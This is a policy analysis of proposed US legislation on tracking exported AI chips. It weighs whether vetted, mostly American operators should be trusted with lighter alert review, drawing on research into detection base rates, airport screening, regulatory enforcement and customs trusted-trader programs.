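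If Commerce does require reports, however, BIS could receive far more of them than under the 2025 draft. The 2025 wording would have produced a small number of serious reports, because a chip that stops responding isn't credible information that someone has moved it. The June wording could make operators report such chips because their location can't be confirmed, producing the many innocent alerts that make a trusted tier attractive. The June text does tell Commerce to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before a report is due. This gives every operator a grace period, which Commerce might be able to make longer for some than for others.

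### An operator without alerts

The attestation option goes further than discounting alerts, because an operator that relies on attestation alone may never run the check that would produce an alert.

Two hypothetical operators each have 100,000 chips in Malaysia. One checks every chip daily. If one check in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason, as assumed earlier, that operator produces about 3,650 innocent alerts a year. The other sends Commerce a signed attestation every six months and produces none.

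If an employee at each company steals 40 chips, the chips stolen from the first company stop responding. That gives BIS evidence of the theft, though BIS might overlook it among the other alerts, particularly if the employee has forged repair tickets. BIS learns of the theft at the second company only if the company's own count catches it and the company then admits it. A reporting rule would help somewhat, since an attestation that leaves out 40 chips would presumably count as a failure to confirm where they are. But the report would still come from the operator, on the operator's timetable.

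An operator that only attests never runs the timing check, so attestation also rules out the best evidence tracking can provide, which is a fast reply from the wrong region.

If an operator only attests, BIS also has no past alerts to review. With chip tracking, investigators who discover in 2029 that a warehouse manager has been selling chips for two years can search old alerts from his site, including those BIS had given low priority. With attestation alone, they would have only four signed statements saying that everything was fine.

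Commerce could limit these problems. Under the June text, it could itself check the location and ownership of any exported chip, keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from almost anyone involved in selling, shipping or guarding the chips. It could also require a combination of mechanisms. Violating the act would count as violating the main export control statute, so a knowingly false attestation could bring penalties.

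But most of these powers are optional, and Commerce, which is short of analysts, may not use them much. An attestation is reliable only if the underlying count is accurate, and the bill sets neither a method for counting nor an interval between attestations. Commerce would first indicate its intentions in a report to Congress, due 210 days after enactment, which must identify the mechanisms it plans to propose. Proposed regulations would follow within 270 days.

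### Trusted United States persons

The AI OVERWATCH Act is mainly about sales to China, but it also comes closer than the other bill to creating a formal trusted-operator tier. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as examples of the cloud providers it would help.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in April 2026. Under the bill, Commerce would designate certain American companies as "trusted United States persons". A designated company could send advanced chips abroad without the usual licenses, except to Macau, Hong Kong or a Country Group D:5 country. The company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were in operation.

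The words "once in operation" exclude the period before installation, when a reseller or freight company could hold the chips. Tracking software on the host machine can't detect uninstalled chips either, so the control condition and the location checks would begin at about the same time, after some of the easiest opportunities for theft have passed.

To earn the designation, a company would have to meet these conditions, which Commerce would turn into detailed regulations:

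- It has reasonable standards for physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, repair and disposal.
- Entities based mainly in countries of concern, such as China and Russia, hold no more than 10 percent of its ultimate beneficial ownership in total.
- It meets "robust know-your-customer standards", which means checking who its customers are.
- It keeps at least half of its computing power, measured by total processing performance, in the United States.
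- It prefers chips and components from factories that support American chip manufacturing.

The company would also need an annual "audit or attestation" covering every condition except the preference for American manufacturing. The bill's wording would let Commerce either insist on an outside audit or accept the company's own statement.

The limit on capacity abroad does little to contain a loss of chips. A company with a million identical chips could put 500,000 abroad, all in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have capped that company at 70,000 there. The limit makes more sense as a way to keep computing power in the United States. The preference for American factories also has no obvious connection to smuggling.

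The sponsors tightened the terms over time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), introduced in December 2025, had no customer checks. Its ownership condition lacked the word "aggregate", so a company might have argued that three Chinese investors with 8 percent each were acceptable because none held more than 10. The exemption covered every destination except six named countries, and that list omitted several countries under US arms embargoes. The stricter terms appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 proposal by Representative Brian Mast of Florida to add the act to the House defense bill. Huizenga's amendment has the same title.

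The exemption partly duplicates what American companies already have. In the five countries that BIS singled out in November, a US-headquartered company needs no license under the new requirement, vetted or not. Trusted status would therefore matter mainly elsewhere, such as in countries where BIS requires licenses for older national security or missile technology reasons. A US-headquartered company that operates only in Malaysia and Singapore would have little reason to apply, so it would go unvetted unless BIS narrowed the exclusion for such companies.

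Together, the two bills could also let a hyperscaler export chips without anyone outside the company ever counting them, though neither bill spells this out. The company could ship chips to Malaysia without a license because it is headquartered in the US, keep its trusted status with an annual attestation, and satisfy the Chip Security Act with another attestation. Commerce could prevent this by requiring an audit at either stage, but the bills leave that choice to the department.

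### The bills in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Khawam). By mid-July, Senator Banks had gotten it included in the Senate's defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, October 2026) compares a defense bill passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Congressional leaders still had to agree on a common text then.

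They seem to have agreed on the chip measures, since on December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signaled support. Neither act was law as of December 4.

The final text, still unreleased at that point, could differ from the versions above. Faisal writes that the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act includes a ban of at least 18 months on selling the most powerful chips to China, limits on remote access and a 30-day window for Congress to block other sales, but does not mention trusted United States persons. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that operators may still have an alternative to location checks, though attestation alone may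 not be enough.

Supporters may not all have the same bill in mind. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs both acts, as saying that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing its destination country. A chip covered only by an operator's attestation would have no such tag.

### The case for favoring American headquarters

Khawam gives a diplomatic argument for the trusted-person exemption. Sending chips even to close allies can require complicated licensing, and the delay could push those countries toward Chinese suppliers. Easier exports for American cloud companies would keep those allies on American technology. This is a reasonable argument for faster licensing, but it has no bearing on how quickly BIS should ask about a missing chip, because contacting a company like Microsoft doesn't delay exports to allies.

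One argument in Huizenga's text, continuous control, does bear on alerts. An exporter that sells chips to a reseller in Singapore soon knows nothing about them. A hyperscaler that buys chips for its own data center installs, runs, repairs and eventually destroys them, and it has a commercial reason to notice when an expensive machine disappears. Its records should therefore be better than those of a company that passes chips on. Because the argument depends on control, it would apply just as well to a Japanese company that ran its own data centers.

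Headquarters matter more directly for enforcement. An American company has executives, bank accounts and property that American courts can easily reach. Investigators can demand its repair records and question its managers, and it will have to pay any fine. A front company in Kuala Lumpur can close and reopen under another name before US authorities act. Foreign companies still risk penalties, because BIS warned in the November rule that it could put foreign evaders on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. A foreign operator with large expansion plans would take that seriously.

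Attestation would also save BIS a lot of work. If a million chips abroad were subject to daily checks, BIS would face 100 false alarms a day at the rate used above and need fifty analysts to clear them. If American operators held 800,000 of those chips and attested instead, BIS would face 20 false alarms a day and need ten analysts, who could give each neocloud alert proper attention. Whether the savings justify the lighter checks depends on how many thefts would occur among the 800,000 attested chips.

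### The case against

The location of a company's headquarters is a weak guide to how the company behaves. The parent company's executives may work in the United States while the person most likely to steal a chip is a contractor in Johor. Under the five-country exclusion, a year-old American company with 300 chips in a rented room could qualify, while a Singaporean operator with ten years of clean inventories would need a license. A smuggler might set up an American company to take advantage of this. He would run a greater risk of prosecution, but he might not need to deceive BIS in advance.

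The trusted-person exemption partly addresses this by adding vetting, but its ownership cap and domestic capacity rule mostly concern foreign influence and industrial policy. The conditions on repair, disposal and security are the ones that could reduce theft, and a foreign operator could meet them equally well.

Established companies would gain from the arrangement whether or not they were more careful. While a Malaysian operator waits for a license, a nearby American one can install its chips, so customers in a hurry would have reason to choose the American operator. Private vetting doesn't help the Malaysian operator, as the sales executive at International Computer Concepts complained. A company with a huge domestic fleet would easily pass the capacity rule, but an American startup that built most of its data centers in Southeast Asia would fail because more than half of its computing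 power would be abroad. As the favored companies grew, a larger share of exported chips could move from location checks to attestations.

Neither bill excludes foreign companies outright. The Chip Security Act lets Commerce recognize other reliable entities, and the AI OVERWATCH Act tells Commerce to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries. But neither provision requires Commerce to approve anyone, so a company from Malaysia or Brazil would depend on Commerce's discretion.

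Another objection is that an attestation is a company's report on itself. Khawam relays a related criticism from Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, about a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The rule requires exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers screen their own users. Egan and Sanders found "significant verification challenges", partly because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. The criticism applies less strongly to a hyperscaler, which would be vouching for machines in its own buildings, though it would still choose how to count them.

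The attestation option also fits poorly with the bill's original rationale. In the 2025 House draft, the sponsors argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger, faster shipments to partners. On that reasoning, a company gets easier exports in return for accepting tracking. A hyperscaler that used attestation to avoid tracking would get easier exports because of where it is headquartered, without helping to detect smuggling.

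Commerce could keep most of the savings and still preserve the evidence by letting American operators attest to their totals while requiring them to run location checks and keep the results. Operators would have to report any reply from the wrong region at once and open the other results to random inspection. The June text allows this combination. It would add little work for a company like Alphabet, which reportedly already tracks its in-house chips to guard against theft.

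## How much vetting should lower an alert's priority in theory

Even if Commerce required every large operator to run location checks and keep the results, BIS would still have to decide how many of a trusted operator's alerts to investigate and how long the others could wait. Statisticians, economists and security researchers have studied similar problems, mostly at airports and polluting factories. Their work supports lowering the priority of a trusted operator's alerts by a lot if smugglers don't react to the change, and by much less if they do.

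### The base rate

The argument for a discount rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an alert is real. It depends on the base rate, meaning the share of a group's chips that someone has diverted. Call the base rate *b*, the chance that a diverted chip sets off an alert *d*, and the chance that an honest chip does *f*. Then:

share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

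The inputs in this example are invented and cover one month. In both groups, 80 percent of diverted chips set off an alert.

| | Trusted group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Diverted chips | 10 | 250 |
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Honest chips that set off an alert | 0.5% | 2% |
| Real alerts | 8 | 200 |
| False alerts | about 5,000 | 995 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.16% | 17% |

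An ordinary operator's alert is about a hundred times as likely as a trusted operator's to involve a diverted chip. At half a day per alert, BIS would spend about 313 working days for each diverted chip it found in the trusted group, and three days for each in the ordinary group. An agency short of analysts should start with the ordinary group.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did similar arithmetic for software that detects computer break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log entries a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, and more than 99 percent of the alerts from the trusted group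 above are false. If BIS doesn't design a formal discount, its analysts may apply an informal one, because an analyst who has traced 600 alerts from one company to repairs and bad cables will probably not look hard at the next.

The discount should be smaller than the gap in base rates, which is 500-fold here, because a well-run operator has fewer false alerts and so each alert is better evidence. If the trusted group improved its maintenance and cut its false-alert rate to 0.05 percent, 1.6 percent of its alerts would be real, ten times the previous share.

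A fast reply from the wrong region can be strong enough evidence of diversion to outweigh even a very low base rate. Suppose one diverted chip in ten gives such a reply, but only one honest chip in ten million does. The trusted group would then produce an average of one real alert and 0.1 false ones a month. About 91 percent of these alerts would be real, which supports exempting them from any discount.

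An average can also hide a bad site. If all ten diverted chips came from one trusted site with 2,000 chips, that site would produce eight real alerts and about ten false ones. About 45 percent of its alerts would be real, a higher share than in the ordinary group, yet the operator's trusted status would put them last in the queue.

The base rate is the hardest number to obtain. BIS would have to estimate it partly from the diversions it discovered, and it would discover fewer if it investigated fewer alerts. If 1,000 of the trusted group's chips were missing instead of ten, 14 percent of its alerts would be real and the case for a discount would almost disappear. But if BIS closed those alerts without investigating them, it would record no diversion, and supporters of the discount could cite that as proof that it worked. Customs trusted-trader programs provide some evidence on how vetted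 companies behave, but they cover importers and exporters, not chips in data centers.

A grace period is easier to defend because waiting produces information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes "waiting-time policies" for computer alarms with low base rates. With chips, a network fault usually ends and the chip starts replying again, while a stolen chip stays silent. If 90 percent of the false alerts cleared within two weeks, the trusted group would have about 500 false alerts left alongside its eight real ones, and BIS would have about a tenth as many alerts to investigate. However, BIS would start looking for the eight stolen chips two weeks later. In the ordinary group, the same delay would apply to 200 stolen chips, so a grace period makes less sense there.

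### Isolated alerts and clusters

This arithmetic treats each alert as a separate event, which is reasonable when a few chips go silent in different parts of a building. A trusted site with 50,000 chips would have about 250 false alerts in a normal month. If the faults were independent, the total would usually fall between about 220 and 280.

If 10,000 chips at that site went silent at once, BIS could not treat them as 10,000 ordinary alerts with a 0.16 percent chance each, because they would almost certainly have one cause. The network may have failed, or someone may have removed all the chips from a hall. BIS would need to know how often each of those things happens, and the rate at which single boards break would not help it find out.

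Suppose an outage of this size hits such a site once every ten years and a mass removal happens once every thousand years. About 1 percent of these clusters would then be removals. Each removal would involve 10,000 chips, so the expected loss per cluster is about 100 chips, compared with 0.0016 chips for an isolated alert from the trusted group. A cluster may also take no longer to investigate than a single alert. Applying a discount that makes sense for isolated alerts to clusters would therefore be a serious mistake.

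A thief could also wait for an outage, or cause one, and take 50 chips while none in the hall are reporting. Axelsson mentions old advice among security specialists that a burglar should work during a building's normal hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. BIS could close an outage case only when every chip has reported again or the operator has presented the ones that haven't.

Small clusters are harder to see. If an employee steals 40 chips in a month, about 32 of them set off alerts and the site's monthly total rises from 250 to 282, which could look like ordinary variation. But if the site has 100 technicians, each would normally sign about two or three of the repair tickets behind those alerts, so one who signed 35 would stand out. BIS could find that pattern only if it collected the tickets for the alerts it was not investigating.

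### How a smuggler could test the system

Smugglers, unlike broken cables, can change their behavior when BIS changes its priorities. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) showed how much this matters in a study of CAPS, a computer system that American airports used to select passengers for extra screening.

In one of their examples, an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. It could choose all of them at random, or it could choose the 6 percent with the most suspicious profiles and another 2 percent at random. Terrorists should have more suspicious profiles on average, but a terrorist group can get around the profiling by sending its members on harmless flights to see whom the staff search. Once it finds someone who keeps getting through unsearched, it can send him with a weapon. He then faces only the 2 percent random search, instead of the 8 percent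 he would face if all searches were random.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75 percent of armed terrorists and a basic one catches 25 percent. Under those assumptions, a random system would catch 29 percent of attackers, while profiling would catch 26 percent if a terrorist group could test its members indefinitely. They also simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile quality and number of test flights. When attackers had taken four test flights without being flagged, profiling did worse than random selection, even when the profile was quite accurate.

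A technician at a trusted operator could run a similar test by taking a faulty board out for three weeks with a genuine repair order and seeing whether BIS asked about it. If it did, he would have broken no rule. If nobody asked after several tries, he would have a good idea of what he could steal. An outside smuggler might not need to test, because BIS might publish its list of trusted operators, as it does for validated end users.

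The airport model assumes that the group has plenty of members to test, that their profiles stay the same, and that they know when the staff have flagged them. BIS has some control over the last condition. It could check repair records without telling anyone at the site, or send its questions to the compliance office at headquarters. Random selection helps more, since the group can't predict it no matter how much it tests.

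Martonosi and Barnett (2006) replied in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* that testing can also discourage an attacker. In their example, a terrorist has a 60 percent chance of having a suspicious profile. He would succeed 15 percent of the time with such a profile and 80 percent without one, and he won't attack unless his chance of success is at least 25 percent. If he can't test the system, his overall chance is 41 percent, so he attacks. If he can test it, he gives up whenever the staff flag him, and the probability of a successful attack falls to 32 percent.

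Martonosi and Barnett's point is less reassuring for a trusted tier. Testing the system deters people who learn that they are likely to be scrutinized, but a thief at a company with a large alert discount would usually learn that scrutiny was unlikely. Martonosi and Barnett also found that a small improvement in the basic screening of everyone might help more than an equal improvement in identifying suspicious people. The equivalent for BIS would be to automatically compare every alert, including those no analyst will read, with repair orders and replacement serial numbers.

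Smugglers could also get into the trusted group. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) models three ways this could happen at airports: a terrorist applies for trusted status, a terrorist tricks or coerces a trusted traveler into carrying a weapon, or a trusted traveler turns to terrorism after being vetted. Data centers have close parallels. A smuggler could apply through a front company, an honest operator could have a dishonest tenant, or a warehouse manager could run into debt after his background check and have a motive to help smugglers.

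In one of their cases, screening starts out catching 60 percent of attackers. Half of all travelers then become trusted, and the airport halves the effort it spends on each of them and puts the savings into screening everyone else. Detection falls to about 37 percent among trusted travelers and rises to about 75 percent among the rest, so the airport catches more attackers overall as long as fewer than about 39 percent of them use the trusted line. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), which summarizes research by the same group, stresses that a trusted tier helps only if the savings go into screening everyone else. If BIS used an alert discount to cut its analyst budget, it would lose detection at the trusted operators without gaining any elsewhere.

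### Checking in proportion to the square root of risk

Suppose BIS can't investigate everything and chooses chips to check at random, with better odds of picking riskier ones. Under certain assumptions, checking a chip 500 times as often if it is 500 times as likely to be missing is no better than ignoring risk altogether, as Press (2009) proved in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*.

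Press imagined a population with one wrongdoer. The authorities know each person's probability *p* of being that wrongdoer. They pick people one at a time, with probability *q* for each person, and keep no record of whom they have cleared. Reaching a given person takes 1/*q* picks on average, so the expected length of the search is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone. If *q* equals *p*, every term is 1 and the sum is the size of the population, the same as under uniform sampling. The authorities waste time by repeatedly searching the same suspicious but innocent people.

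The sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of a traveler who is nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist and should therefore be screened three times as often.

In the invented example, an ordinary operator's chip is 500 times as likely to be missing as a trusted operator's. The square root of 500 is about 22, so under the square-root rule BIS should check each ordinary chip about 22 times as often as each trusted one. The trusted group would still receive 47 percent of all checks because it is so much larger. If BIS checked in direct proportion to risk, the trusted group would receive about 4 percent. Finding a single missing chip would take about 173,000 checks on average under the square-root rule, compared with 1,050,000 if BIS checked in proportion to risk or checked every chip equally often.

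These figures apply to random checks of chips, whether or not the chips have set off an alert. For choosing among alerts, the relevant figures are 17 percent and 0.16 percent, which differ by a factor of about 105. The square root of 105 is about 10, so BIS would investigate alerts from ordinary operators about ten times as often as alerts from trusted operators.

The gap narrows further if theft is harder to recognize at trusted operators. Press also considered a checker who sometimes checks the wrongdoer without recognizing him, and showed that people who are harder to recognize need more checks. A large company's repair records look professional, and a dishonest manager there may know what an inspector expects. If an inspector were a quarter as likely to recognize a theft at a trusted operator, the 22-fold difference would fall to 11-fold.

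Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argued that Press's square-root rule doesn't suit airports. The rule minimizes the time to find someone who keeps passing through checkpoints, but a suicide bomber passes through only once with his bomb. Staff should therefore search the most suspicious people first, until they run out of capacity. In Meng's example, where staff can search 220 of 880 passengers, the attacker escapes 15 percent of the time if they search the riskiest people, about 34 percent under the square-root rule and 75 percent under uniform sampling.

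Chip theft has features of both problems. If BIS wants to stop a particular box before it leaves Malaysia, it has one chance, so it should follow Meng and work through the ordinary group's alerts first. Press's model fits better if BIS wants to catch a manager who sells a few chips every month, because it has many chances to do so. An investigation that comes too late to recover the first ten chips can still prevent the loss of a hundred more.

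Both rules also assume that BIS knows the risks and that smugglers don't adapt to the rule. Meng noted that real terrorists might exploit any non-uniform rule. Meng also showed that as the number of chances to catch the wrongdoer grows, the strategy that best limits the risk of never catching them approaches uniform sampling, which requires no estimate of risk. So there is a case for assigning some checks at random across all operators, particularly in the early years, when BIS would be guessing at the base rates.

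### Inspecting firms according to their record

BIS could also decide how closely to monitor each operator based on the operator's record. Harrington developed the classic model of this approach in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small.

In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a bad group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. If inspectors catch a firm in the good group breaking the rules, the regulator moves it to the bad group. If they find a firm in the bad group obeying the rules, it has a chance of returning to the good group. That chance gives firms in the bad group a reason to comply even when compliance costs more than the expected fine.

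This is a weaker argument for a trusted tier than it seems, because the regulator gets more compliance for its money by tolerating violations among the firms it inspects least. Firms with very low compliance costs always obey, and firms with very high costs never do. Those in between obey while in the bad group and cheat while in the good one.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's model on 114 students. Each student played a firm that repeatedly chose whether to comply. Firms in the good group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the bad group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. When compliance cost 200 and firms could easily return to the good group, students complied 63 percent of the time in the bad group and 11 percent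 in the good group. This is the pattern Harrington predicted, although students playing for about $13 are a poor guide to how a hyperscaler would behave.

Friesen (2001) showed in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that dividing firms this way gives no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always obeys pays the same compliance cost in either group, so moving it to the bad group would not penalize it. To make every firm obey, the regulator must inspect the good group as often as it would without groups. A regulator may accept partial compliance for some kinds of pollution, but BIS presumably wants almost no diversion.

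For regulators who can accept partial compliance, Friesen proposed moving firms into a closely inspected group at random and releasing them only after a clean inspection. BIS could borrow the random element by giving every trusted operator an occasional, unannounced month of full alert review. It should not copy the rest of the scheme, which leaves firms outside the closely inspected group with no inspections.

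Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and the regulator knows their compliance costs, and need not hold otherwise. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation for the high compliance, in which an agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better behavior elsewhere. Such a bargain would be risky for BIS, because an operator's excellent records at its other sites don't make a chip that reaches Shenzhen any less useful there.

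False findings are also a problem for record-based systems. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a variant with a third group that firms can never leave. If inspectors sometimes blame an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up there. Large operators would end up there first because they generate more alerts. An operator with a million chips and 5,000 alerts a month would face a wrongful finding every 20 months on average, even if BIS wrongly blamed it in only one alert out of 100,000. BIS would need to judge operators by their rate of unexplained losses and let old findings expire.

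Record-based inspection looks better in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026), a study of 7,379 industrial plants in Texas. When inspectors find violations at one plant, the state scrutinizes all of the company's plants more closely. Leisten and Vreugdenhil estimated the effect of raising plants' chance of inspection by an average of 10 percentage points. For companies with several plants, targeting the extra inspections by the company's record cut the estimated social cost of pollution by 76 percent compared with spreading them regardless of record, while targeting them by each plant's own record cut it by 55 percent.

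Most of that benefit came from deterrence, because owners knew that one bad plant would count against them at all their plants. BIS could do the same by suspending an operator's discount at every site after an unexplained loss at one. But the Texas companies tend to have simple structures, and some are one person who owns a few gas stations. That owner can visit every site, while a hyperscaler's executives may never meet the people who handle its retired chips. The deterrent also depends partly on the regulator's ability to commit to its policy.

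Shimshack and Ward (2018) give a reason to maintain a strong threat against operators with good records. They studied enforcement of the Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. Regulators seldom have to carry out the threat against these firms, so maintaining it takes few resources, even though the firms are no more afraid of punishment than others. BIS might likewise be able to investigate very thoroughly whenever something looks wrong at a trusted operator, because it would need few such investigations.

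### When the threat of revocation deters

A trusted operator has more to lose than the firms in Harrington's model. Harrington's good group gets only lighter inspections and fines, which are worth nothing to a firm that always obeys. Trusted status could also bring faster licensing, which is valuable to an honest operator too. The threat of losing faster licensing can therefore deter diversion in a way that lower alert priority can't. Lower priority saves an honest company some paperwork, but it would mainly benefit a company that is diverting chips.

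Suppose an operator would gain *G* from a diversion. If BIS catches it, the operator pays a fine *F* and loses its status, worth *V*. If *D* is the probability that BIS detects the diversion and acts on it, the expected penalty is *D* × (*F* + *V*). Diversion doesn't pay as long as:

*D* > *G* / (*F* + *V*)

If, for illustration, the gain is $20 million, the fine is $50 million and the status is worth $500 million, *D* must exceed 20/550, or 3.6 percent. If the operator believes that BIS would never revoke its status, *V* drops out and the threshold is 20/50, or 40 percent. If the operator thinks BIS might revoke its status, the threshold falls between the two. For example, it is 20 percent if the operator sees a 10 percent chance of revocation after being caught.

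A threshold of 3.6 percent allows some kinds of discount. At $40,000 a chip, a $20 million diversion involves 500 chips, of which about 400 would set off alerts. If BIS investigated a random tenth of those alerts, it would almost certainly look at some of the diverted chips. Detection would then depend mainly on whether the investigator recognized the paperwork as forged, and one forger probably wrote all of it. If the investigator had a 5 percent chance of recognizing the forgery, the threat of revocation would be just enough to deter the operator, but a fine alone would be far too small.

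If BIS instead closed the alerts based on the operator's attestation, it would have to rely on a whistleblower, a customs seizure or a visit, and the detection rate could easily fall below 3.6 percent. The two discounts might save similar amounts of work but have very different effects on deterrence.

The status can also lose its value. An operator has little use for fast licensing if it plans to sell its data centers next year, or if BIS is about to lift the license requirement for its country. Its threshold would then move toward 40 percent, but it would keep its good record and its alert discount.

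### Employees, tenants and very large operators

The calculation assumes that one decision-maker collects the gain and bears the loss. That fits a small company whose owner is the smuggler, but not a large operator with a dishonest employee.

A warehouse manager might be able to make $300,000 by selling ten chips. If losing his job and going to prison would be as bad for him as losing $1.5 million, he will be tempted unless the chance of detection exceeds 20 percent. The company's trusted-operator status may be worth $500 million to the company, but that doesn't affect his decision. A 5 percent chance of detection could therefore deter the company from diverting chips while doing very little to deter him.

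The company's incentive to watch the manager also depends on the chance of detection. If BIS held it fully responsible for his theft, a 5 percent chance of detection would cost it $27.5 million on average, and it would spend heavily on cameras and stock counts to avoid that. If an alert discount cut the detection rate to 0.5 percent, the expected cost would fall to $2.75 million, and the amount worth spending on security would fall too. But BIS would probably not revoke a hyperscaler's status over ten chips, so the real incentive is weaker than either figure suggests. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) noted that regulators had begun to penalize individual employees and officers more often. Prosecuting the manager would address his incentives directly, if someone investigated the alert.

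Tenants create a similar gap, because a tenant that diverts its own chips keeps the proceeds while the operator risks its status for something it may not have been able to see. If the tenant is a shell company, it may have no assets to fine and no reputation to lose. Lowering the priority of alerts about a tenant's chips would therefore require vetting the tenant itself.

The threat of revocation may also be weaker for large companies. Revoking an American hyperscaler's status would hurt its customers, possibly including government agencies, so BIS might hesitate. Suppose a hyperscaler values its status at $5 billion and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that BIS would revoke that status after a serious diversion. Its expected loss from revocation is then $50 million. With the same fine and gain, the detection threshold is 20 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the smaller operator. BIS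 could deter diversion somewhat better by threatening a smaller penalty that it was willing to impose. If it suspended only the site where the diversion happened, which cost the company $100 million, and did so four times out of five, the threshold would fall to about 15 percent.

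## What customs trusted-trader programs have shown

Customs agencies have been giving vetted companies lighter checks for about 25 years. The US program, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), began in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wanted to keep weapons and contraband out of the country without opening every container. It offered fewer inspections to companies that met its security standards so that its officers could inspect other companies' cargo more closely.

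A trusted-operator tier for data centers would rest on much the same bargain. C-TPAT is large enough to have a track record. It had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. By CBP's count, members accounted for more than 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. About 30 percent of members are importers, and the others include trucking companies, foreign manufacturers, customs brokers, airlines and shipping lines.

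C-TPAT mainly eases inspections, which is a different privilege from lower alert priority. But CBP has also had to decide how to respond when contraband turns up in a trusted company's cargo, a problem much closer to the one BIS would face with a missing chip.

### From application to Tier 3

A company joins C-TPAT and moves up in five steps:

1. It applies online, signs an agreement to take part, and submits a security profile describing how it protects its cargo.
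2. CBP compares the profile with the minimum security criteria for that type of company, within 90 days if practicable.
3. CBP checks the company's history of customs violations. If it finds no problem, the company becomes a certified member, or Tier 1.
4. Within about a year, a CBP specialist visits to confirm that the security measures exist. CBP calls this validation. A company that meets the criteria reaches Tier 2, and one that exceeds them reaches Tier 3.
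5. CBP validates the company again at least every four years.

The criteria cover fences, container seals, staff screening, cybersecurity and the choice of business partners. Many call for written procedures. Some are more demanding. For example, shipping lines on high-risk routes must have outside auditors check their vessels' security at least five times a year. A member must also begin its own investigation as soon as it learns of a security incident.

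CBP's Automated Targeting System applies hundreds of rules to the data on each arriving shipment to give it a risk score, and a high score makes an examination more likely. C-TPAT membership lowers the score, and higher tiers can get larger reductions. The SAFE Port Act of 2006, which gave C-TPAT a basis in law, limits the reduction for Tier 1 members to 20 percent of the high-risk threshold, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008). If the threshold were 100 points, a Tier 1 importer could have at most 20 points taken off. That could bring a shipment that scored 110 below the threshold, but not one that scored 150. Officers may still open any container.

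A cap of this kind would suit chip-tracking alerts. Trusted status could lower the alert score for a chip that doesn't reply by a few points, but it could never lower a score enough to hide a fast reply from the wrong region.

When CBP selects a C-TPAT member's shipment for examination, it moves that shipment ahead of non-members' shipments where it can, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017). This benefit is the opposite of an alert discount, because CBP tries to examine a trusted company's suspicious cargo sooner. Importers want this because a container stuck at the port costs them money. A data center loses nothing while an alert stays open, so an honest operator has little reason to ask for a quick review, and a dishonest one has good reason to prefer delay.

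### What a validation visit verifies

At first CBP granted companies benefits as soon as they applied. From February 2004 it granted them only after reviewing a company's paperwork and violation history, but it still didn't wait to visit the company. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that in three years CBP had validated only 409 companies, about 10 percent of certified members. The others could get lighter inspection based largely on their own descriptions of their security.

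The visits were also gentle. CBP and the company agreed beforehand on what the specialist would look at and where. CBP discouraged its specialists from developing a checklist because it did not want to appear to be auditing a partner. When GAO asked to see some completed validations, CBP itself chose six files. In one, the team had gone to Central America even though the company, a major retailer, imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia. Six files are too few to establish how common this was.

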